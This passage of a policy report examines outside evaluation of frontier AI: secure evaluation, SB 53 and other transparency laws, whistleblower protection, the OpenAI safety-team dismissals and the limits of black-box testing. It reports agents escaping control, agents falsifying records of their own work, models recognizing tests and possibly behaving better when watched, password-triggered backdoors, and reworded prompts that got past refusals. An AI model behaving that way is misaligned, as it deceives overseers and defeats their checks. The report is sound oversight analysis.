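Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions in advance, it can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score will no longer mean much. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for secure evaluation protect the developer and neglect the evaluator.

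They define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information the evaluator requires. Similarly, let P_E be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R_M what the owner requires. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps contain something:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

For example, the evaluator needs the model's activations, which the developer wants to keep private. The developer also wants to monitor the evaluator for misuse, but doing so would reveal the test questions.

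Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows why secrecy about a test can matter. Software in its cars recognized official tests from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and turned the emission controls down the rest of the time. An AI developer usually knows when an evaluator is using its servers, so it would not need to detect a test automatically. It could even give the evaluator a different version of the model from the one it sells. Attestation could help, since the chip's report can identify exactly which model it ran. The developer could then show that it had released the same version the evaluator tested.

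Bucknall and colleagues discuss only one working demonstration of mutual privacy, which ran a benchmark (a standard set of questions) in a protected environment. The demonstration kept the model's weights private but revealed its architecture to the evaluator, and it did not test methods that need deeper access, such as probes.

Hiding an evaluation's methods from the developer can make the evaluation worse. After METR, then part of ARC, evaluated an early Claude model, Anthropic's staff realized that they could have helped METR find more concerning behavior if they had known more about its methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they would rather give evaluators more information about the model than let developers see the test, even if evaluators spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

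Under the EU's implementing regulation, the Commission can make a developer switch off logging of what evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. But the same logs help catch intruders. METR took three weeks to notice that an attacker was using its stolen key, and without logs it might have taken longer. A neutral intermediary, which Bucknall and colleagues also suggest, could keep the logs and show them to the developer only if something went wrong. Both sides would have to accept the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control.

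### What remains of "only"

Law and technology weaken different parts of the argument for trusted partners.

| Premise | What law changes | What technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall copied weights | Nothing | Evaluators can work without ever holding a copy |
| Lawsuits cannot repair the harm, so someone must screen people first | The state can do the screening | Less depends on screening, except in tests of capable agents |
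| Screening works only for a few people | Public money can pay for more of it | Each additional person adds less risk |
| Staff speak candidly only to people they trust | Inspectors can demand records and punish lies, but cannot make staff volunteer what they know | Nothing |
| Developers can refuse | They face fines or loss of the market, where the law applies | Nothing, since the developer still has to load the model |
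| Who must now be trusted | The regulator and the experts it appoints | The chipmaker, the people who review the software and whoever runs the facility |

Neither law nor technology is enough by itself. A law that forced developers to hand copies of their weights to dozens of inspectors would create the risk that supporters of trusted partnerships fear most. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed requirement for outside evaluation could significantly compromise the security of models. Developers could ignore a secure facility if outsiders had no legal right of access. A legal right and a secure facility together could let an outsider whom the developer neither chose nor trusts run experiments on its weights. Deep access for experiments can therefore probably work without the developer's trust, although nobody has yet shown this with a frontier model.

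The claim is more plausible for access to a company's staff. Employees at Davis-Besse misled inspectors who had a legal right to be there, so the law may never fully replace the candor that a trusted partner can get from staff.

The new trusted parties can also fail on a larger scale than a single evaluator. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people from the agency that handled its security clearances. A regulator that kept copies of several developers' weights would be an equally attractive target, and a flaw in one widely used chip could expose every evaluation that relied on it. Regulators should therefore avoid holding weights. They should examine each model on separate hardware, preferably under the developer's physical security with independent guards or seals.

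The Commission could try this under existing law with a model that the AI Act covers. Its rules let it specify the technical means by which a developer must provide access, so it could order a developer to load a model into a protected facility and let appointed experts run their analyses there. Someone would first have to build the interface and show that it works.

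## Transparency mandates and whistleblower protections

A government can also learn about a model without sending anyone in to examine it. A transparency mandate requires the developer to publish safety information or report it to officials. If the developer hides something, an employee who knows about it can report it, and whistleblower law is meant to protect that employee from retaliation. Supporters of trusted partnerships count on both measures for the adversarial accountability that a partner cannot provide. Neither adds to the risk of theft, because no outsider receives the weights.

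### What developers must publish and report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 53 covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a company that used 6 × 10²⁵ calculations for a model's first training run and 5 × 10²⁵ for later training would be covered. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

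A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company largely decides what the framework contains, but must then follow it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have contributed to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

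When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but it has to describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. METR's four-company report of May 2026 gave readers less information, since the companies could remove supporting details without noting the removal.

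Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the public will get an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

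New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to SB 53. New York's law gives developers less time than California's to report an incident, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice send their full safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. The developers publish only summaries of these documents, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

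| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Similar to SB 53 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Published | Framework and a report with each release | Framework and a report with each release | Summaries, where needed |
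| Confidential | Incidents, risks from internal use | Incidents | Full framework, full model reports, serious incidents |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
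| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, but the Commission has enforced the AI Act's duties since August 2026 |

For a company with annual sales of $40 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $1.2 billion, while California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which the company takes in about every 13 minutes. Suppose an honest risk report would delay a model by a month and cost the company $100 million in sales. Even if California were certain to discover a false report, the maximum penalty for that violation would be 1 percent of what the company gained by lying. A developer's reasons to comply therefore have to come mostly from elsewhere, such as its reputation, its investors or other lawsuits.

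Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal pre-emption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections, though a federal standard might follow. President Trump had also ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but a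 president cannot repeal a state law by order.

### What the mandates leave out

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer would have to report the theft of a leading model's weights only if it led to death, injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The EU's code, by contrast, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights.

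The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also fell outside SB 53. State officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The part of the law's definition of a reportable incident that most arguably applies covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior. METR did find that OpenAI's agents had falsified some records of their own work. But the law also requires that the deception demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it does not specify how to measure that.

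State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Models that a company uses only internally get much less public scrutiny. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a model, but does not count giving a model to an outsider for evaluation as deployment. A company could use a powerful model for a year to write code and run experiments, and the state would receive only confidential summaries of the risk. OpenAI also bans publication of Transluce's results about internal-only models, so the public could learn nothing about such a model from either the mandate or the trusted partner.

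Outsiders may not be able to tell which companies SB 53 covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, could identify only two companies above the computing threshold in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Only OpenAI was also known to exceed the revenue threshold. Anthropic had nevertheless published a compliance framework for the law a month earlier. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use for training, and Anthropic treats that information as commercially sensitive. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider definitions that outsiders can verify when it recommends changes to the thresholds, but the first recommendations are not due until January 2027.

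### What companies disclose voluntarily

The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how little AI companies disclose voluntarily. Companies earn one point for each of 100 items of information they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each, but IBM scored 95, so extensive disclosure is possible despite commercial secrecy.

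Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores OpenAI item by item, based on its o3 and o4-mini models. The first 29 items cover training data, computing power and related resources. OpenAI scored one point out of 29, for naming the program it uses to collect web pages and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI did not disclose how much data it had used, which companies had licensed data to it, or how much computing power the final training run used. It also named no independent organization with direct access to the training data.

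The points measure how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are, so a company could score well and still release a dangerous model. But some of the missing facts would help an outsider judge the company's other claims. For example, a developer might say its model did badly on a test of biological knowledge because the developer had removed dangerous papers from the training data. Without a description of that data, readers cannot tell whether the explanation is plausible.

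SB 53 would not have changed most of these scores, because it does not require developers to disclose their training data or computing power. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and to give the AI Office information about computing power when it asks.

### Checking a company's own account

Under a transparency mandate, a company produces its own account of what it did. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment that supports SB 53's general approach, also concludes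 that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents.

Outsiders can do some checking by comparing public documents. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no tiers in the documents that OpenAI published with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It concluded that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by failing to follow its own framework, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

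OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under a separate internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But according to the Midas Project, that policy has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI's answer is therefore weaker for loss of control, which the Hugging Face attack had made urgent, than for the categories that overlap, such as cyberattacks.

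The Midas Project needed no access to OpenAI's models or staff to find that the tiers were missing, but it could not have judged whether published tiers were correct. If OpenAI had published "tier one" for loss of control in all three releases, the documents would have matched, and an outsider would have had little basis for a complaint. Under a transparency mandate, outsiders can therefore catch omissions fairly easily, but false assurances are much harder to detect. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but enforcing that ban requires someone to discover that a statement is false.

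California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stronger tools than a watchdog. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November, he sued the company for misleading and endangering the public (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

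The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes three allegations against OpenAI that bear on the value of transparency mandates. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Finally, it accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

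The figure of 80 comes from a state investigation that began after an outside victim noticed a break-in. Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI had filed one for any of those events. If the state is right about the subpoenas, a determined company can also withhold a great deal from an investigator with legal powers, at least for several months.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those older laws cover much more than catastrophic risk. Under the unfair competition law, a court can impose up to $2,500 per violation, and courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation. At that rate, 10,000 violations would allow a penalty of $25 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million under SB 53 for the three breaches that the Midas Project alleged. By early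 December, there was no sign that California had collected any penalty under SB 53.

### Whom whistleblower law protects

SB 53 adds to a general California law that already protected employees who report suspected illegal conduct. LawAI explains how the two laws work together.

| Person | Protected when reporting | Protected when reporting to |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A suspected violation of law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
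| An employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has happened | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a similarly responsible colleague with authority to investigate |
| A contractor | Nothing, unless a court treats the person as an employee | No one |
| An outside evaluator | Nothing, as far as retaliation by the developer is concerned | No one |

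The main advance is the protection for reporting a danger before anyone breaks the law, but it is hard to use. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model will escape and cause $5 billion of damage. The damage would be large enough, but the engineer has to decide whether a court would call the danger "specific and substantial". LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from coming forward. If the engineer expected 40 deaths instead, the danger would fall below the threshold however likely it was, but New York's general whistleblower law covers dangers to even one person.

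It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. The group could include anyone who works on information security, or it might cover only a few members of a safety team. An employee outside the group is still protected when reporting a violation of SB 53, but not when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

A court can order a developer to stop retaliating while a case proceeds, and must consider whether the retaliation is frightening other staff. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, so the main deterrent for a large company is a lawsuit by the employee.

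Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) found the protections inadequate overall but welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights. Anonymity may offer little protection in practice. If only eight people knew that a monitoring system had failed, managers could probably guess who had reported it, and SB 53 does not explicitly prohibit them from trying to find out.

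Neither SB 53 nor the general law explicitly protects an employee who goes to a journalist or publishes a warning, even in an emergency. An official who receives a report may also have little power to act on it. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous activity is legal, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to force a company to change its behavior.

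### Embedded evaluators and the federal bill

SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover embedded evaluators, because the developer does not employ them. If an evaluator told the attorney general about a danger and the developer then canceled the partnership, the evaluator would have no retaliation claim under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law probably protects evaluators from being fired by their own employer for reporting a violation, but it does not require a developer to restore their access.

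Confidentiality agreements add to the problem. OpenAI's published terms make an exception for disclosures that the law requires, but this does not cover a voluntary tip to the attorney general. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people, including contractors, immunity under trade-secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who reported a dangerous but legal practice would not clearly qualify.

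The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and independent contractors across the United States who report security vulnerabilities or substantial dangers to public safety, health or national security. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that either chamber had passed the bill, which will expire if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January.

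European law protects more people than US law does. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers contractors and people who work for them, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It also protects some public disclosures, such as when a person has good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. LawAI adds that the directive extends to family members, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. An evaluator embedded in a company's Dublin office could therefore have stronger rights than one in its San Francisco office.

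### The OpenAI dismissals

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the attack and on preserving people's ability to monitor models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies Wang as a program manager on the safety team. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

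On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to keep its models open to monitoring, honor its commitment to embedded evaluators, and let its researchers talk openly with outside researchers. They wrote that their abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or greatly restricting outside auditors' access.

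None of these facts is in dispute. The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed the three.

The three former employees said OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak said the only reason given, orally and without details, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied this, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. All three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra to The Information, a news site. Balesni called the official reasons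 a pretext, NPR reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once and that the conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An unnamed research leader wrote to staff that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company did not publicly say what information the three had mishandled.

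On October 22, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. They had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI considered unapproved, though the company said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relayed the report and noted that OpenAI's public statement had not mentioned Signal.

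The disappearing messages do not settle the dispute. A company has a legitimate interest in knowing what its staff send to outsiders, and it cannot check deleted messages. But the researchers also cannot use them to prove that they shared nothing secret. People who expect retaliation might use such messages for the same reason as people who leak. Without the company's evidence, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a real breach, used a minor one as an excuse, or did some of both. METR, which knew what Korbak had told it, declined to comment.

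One of the fears expressed in the letter did not come true, because OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The agreement was narrow, but nothing public shows that this was because of the dismissals.

### Whether the law would have protected the three

Existing law would probably not have protected the conversations with METR. SB 53 protects a conversation only if it meets three tests, and the last is the hardest to meet.

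All three were employees, as required. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitoring and on a major incident, so a court could well find that they were responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Wang's case is less certain, because a program manager might coordinate such work without being responsible for it.

To be protected, a disclosure must also reveal a violation or a catastrophic danger, which explaining a log file to METR does not do. Telling METR that OpenAI could no longer monitor a powerful model might qualify, if the speaker had reasonable cause to believe that the loss of monitoring created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

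SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or authorized colleague, and METR is none of these. The law would not cover even an urgent warning about a catastrophe if an OpenAI employee gave it only to METR. Greenblatt was not a protected recipient either, and the law does not explicitly protect a letter posted on social media.

The three researchers would have had a stronger case if they had first raised a qualifying concern with a manager or the attorney general and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Documented, repeated breaches of its information rules might have been enough. The public accounts mention no report to the attorney general and do not describe the researchers' internal complaints in enough detail to show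 whether any qualified.

### How the channels depend on each other

Transparency mandates can extend whistleblower protection to more employees. Suppose a developer's monitoring system for AI agents is off for a weekend, and an engineer reports this to the attorney general. Before SB 53, the company would probably have broken no law, so the engineer would have had little protection. Under SB 53, if the company's published framework promises to monitor every agent at all times, the lapse violates the law, and the law protects any employee who reports it. LawAI points out that employees can now, for the first time, safely contradict what a company says about its safety framework, as long as they do so to the authorities.

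The strength of this protection depends on how precisely the company wrote its promise. If the framework promises only "appropriate monitoring", the engineer will struggle to show that a weekend without monitoring broke that promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise as little as possible, which would make it harder for watchdogs to find violations and for employees to report them safely. Regulators could counter this by requiring some specific commitments, such as what share of agent activity the company will monitor.

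Whistleblowers are also an uncertain replacement for routine checks. An employee has to notice the problem, understand that it matters and be willing to risk a career over it. If 20 people know about a false statement and each has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 64 percent. If a widely publicized dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1 percent, the overall chance falls to 18 percent. People in the same office do not decide independently, so fear could reduce it further.

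Fear would harm trusted partnerships too, because they depend on candor from staff, who have to trust their employer as well as the evaluator. An OpenAI engineer who fully trusts METR might still refuse to answer its questions after seeing what happened to Korbak. Even an engineer who doesn't believe Korbak's account might refuse, out of uncertainty about which answers the company would punish.

OpenAI could remove some of that uncertainty by telling staff in writing what they may share with an embedded evaluator, and by promising not to punish honest answers given through an approved channel. A record of those conversations would help protect trade secrets and employees wrongly accused of leaking. It could also make staff more guarded, so the evaluator or a neutral third party should hold the record and release it only in a dispute. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on retaliation cover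 evaluators, but not the employees who answer their questions.

California could go further by adding accredited evaluators to the list of those employees can safely report dangers to. An employee could then tell METR that a model had become impossible to monitor, with the same protection they would have if they told the attorney general. The evaluator would also need protection, because the developer could otherwise retaliate by ending the partnership.

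## What public black-box testing can establish

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model, without needing the developer's trust or asking an employee to risk a job. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Such tests can sometimes prove a developer wrong but are much less useful for proving that a model is safe.

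### One failure and a thousand clean answers

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give working instructions for making a nerve agent. One correct set of instructions from the model refutes the claim, as long as the tester records the prompt and the model version so that others can reproduce the result. The developer cannot object that the prompt was unusual, because it claimed that no prompt would work.

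A thousand harmless answers prove much less. If a model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This bound comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials. The 3 is approximately the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05.

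| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in 1 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The three million trials in the last row would cost $30,000 at one cent each. A university could afford that, but it would also need a reliable way to grade the answers automatically.

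Outsiders can also test a claim that failures are rare. If a developer says its model fails less than once in 1,000 requests and a tester finds five failures in 1,000 trials, the claim is probably false, since a model that met the claim would fail five or more times in less than 0.4 percent of such tests. But the tester has to report every trial, because someone who ran 20,000 trials and published only the worst 1,000 could make almost any model look bad.

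The formula also requires independent trials. If a tester asks 20 questions in 50 wordings each, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a question, the 1,000 trials provide no more information than 20 would, and the upper bound is about 14 percent.

Even a large and varied test measures only how the model responds to prompts like those in the test, whereas an attacker looks for the one prompt that works. A model with a backdoor triggered by a secret password could pass three million ordinary trials and still misbehave every time someone enters the password. Failed attempts at a task are also weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to do it. A model that fails 1,000 times to break into a test computer might succeed with better tools.

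### When the model recognizes the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. This may not hold if the model can tell when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

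Recognizing a test does not mean that a model will behave differently in it. But suppose a model recognizes a share q of tests and always behaves well in those. The tester then sees failures at a rate of only (1 − q)p, and the upper bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − q))

Suppose a model recognizes 99 percent of tests and never fails when it recognizes one. Then 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 30 percent in ordinary use. The tester doesn't know what share of tests the model recognizes, and if it recognized all of them, no number of clean trials would show how often it fails in ordinary use.

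Public testers have an advantage over trusted partners because they are harder for a developer to single out. A developer knows which account belongs to METR and could treat it differently, but it would struggle to identify a tester who uses an ordinary account and writes like an ordinary customer. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. They also claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong, since a model that recognizes a test could behave differently during it.

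### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Outsiders have used ordinary access to challenge what companies say about their models. In 2023, Google told the US Copyright Office that there was "no copy of the training data" in a model. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang tested four commercial models in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026). They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 percent.

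Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers tried many altered versions of the request. Claude then reproduced 95.8 percent of the book, while GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4 percent before stopping. These results show that the safeguards do not reliably prevent a model from reproducing a book, though lawyers can still argue about whether a model that can do so contains a copy of it. The researchers told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems by then.

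The 4 percent for GPT-4.1 is much harder to interpret. The model may have memorized little of the book, or it may have memorized all of it but refused to continue. An evaluator with access to the weights could try to find out which, for example by measuring the probability the model gives to the next words of the book.

In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested how ChatGPT responds to teenagers. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They also sent 60 prompts on these topics repeatedly and judged 53 percent of the 1,200 responses harmful. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations.

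The group wrote the prompts to elicit harmful answers, so its figure does not show how often real teenagers get them. The figure is also less precise than one from 1,200 independent responses, which would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the model always answered a given prompt the same way, the margin would be about 13 points. Even so, dozens of harmful answers would refute a claim that the safeguards reliably protect children.

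In January 2026, the same group estimated how often people were misusing Grok. Users of X had been asking it to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Grok produced 4.6 million images in 11 days. From a random sample of 20,000, the group estimated that about 3 million of them were sexualized and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The sample came from real use, so the estimate did not depend on prompts invented by testers. By the time the group published, X had already restricted the feature under pressure from regulators. Outsiders can rarely take such a sample, because most conversations with chatbots are private.

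### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had only black-box access and limited documentation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. It pointed out that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, cannot guarantee that there are no failures.

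They also argued that testers who see only outputs can misread them. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault. A model's explanation of a decision may not match how it reached it. And when testers find a fault, they can learn little about its cause from the outputs, so the developer may train the model on the failed examples and leave the cause in place.

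An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues gave the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can only compare sample answers, but an auditor who sees the activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do so, the model would have no basis for treating the two kinds of user differently.

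This evidence is stronger than a list of good answers but still inconclusive, because the auditor's classifier may be too weak to find the information. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for reading a model's internals were imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models was an unsolved problem.

They also noted that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed using other models. Researchers used the gradients of models with public weights to design attacks that also worked on the closed ones. This shows how useful gradients are, but also that outsiders can sometimes get that benefit without the developer's permission.

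Marks and colleagues compared levels of access more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. The result supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team lacked deep access, and the other three might have succeeded because of the training data rather than the weights.

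### How much access an audit needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho asked in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) whether auditors can make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They trained probes (here, small neural networks) to act as auditors, and varied how much of the target model a probe could see, how many queries it could learn from, and how large it was.

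At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the activations of the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of its calculation), starting with the layer closest to the output. Goyal and colleagues ran every combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times on each of three tasks.

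The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of discrimination. The second task was to detect when the developer cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input. The third task was to tell whether a language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues scored the second and third tasks by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

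| Task | Models audited | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a gap between groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
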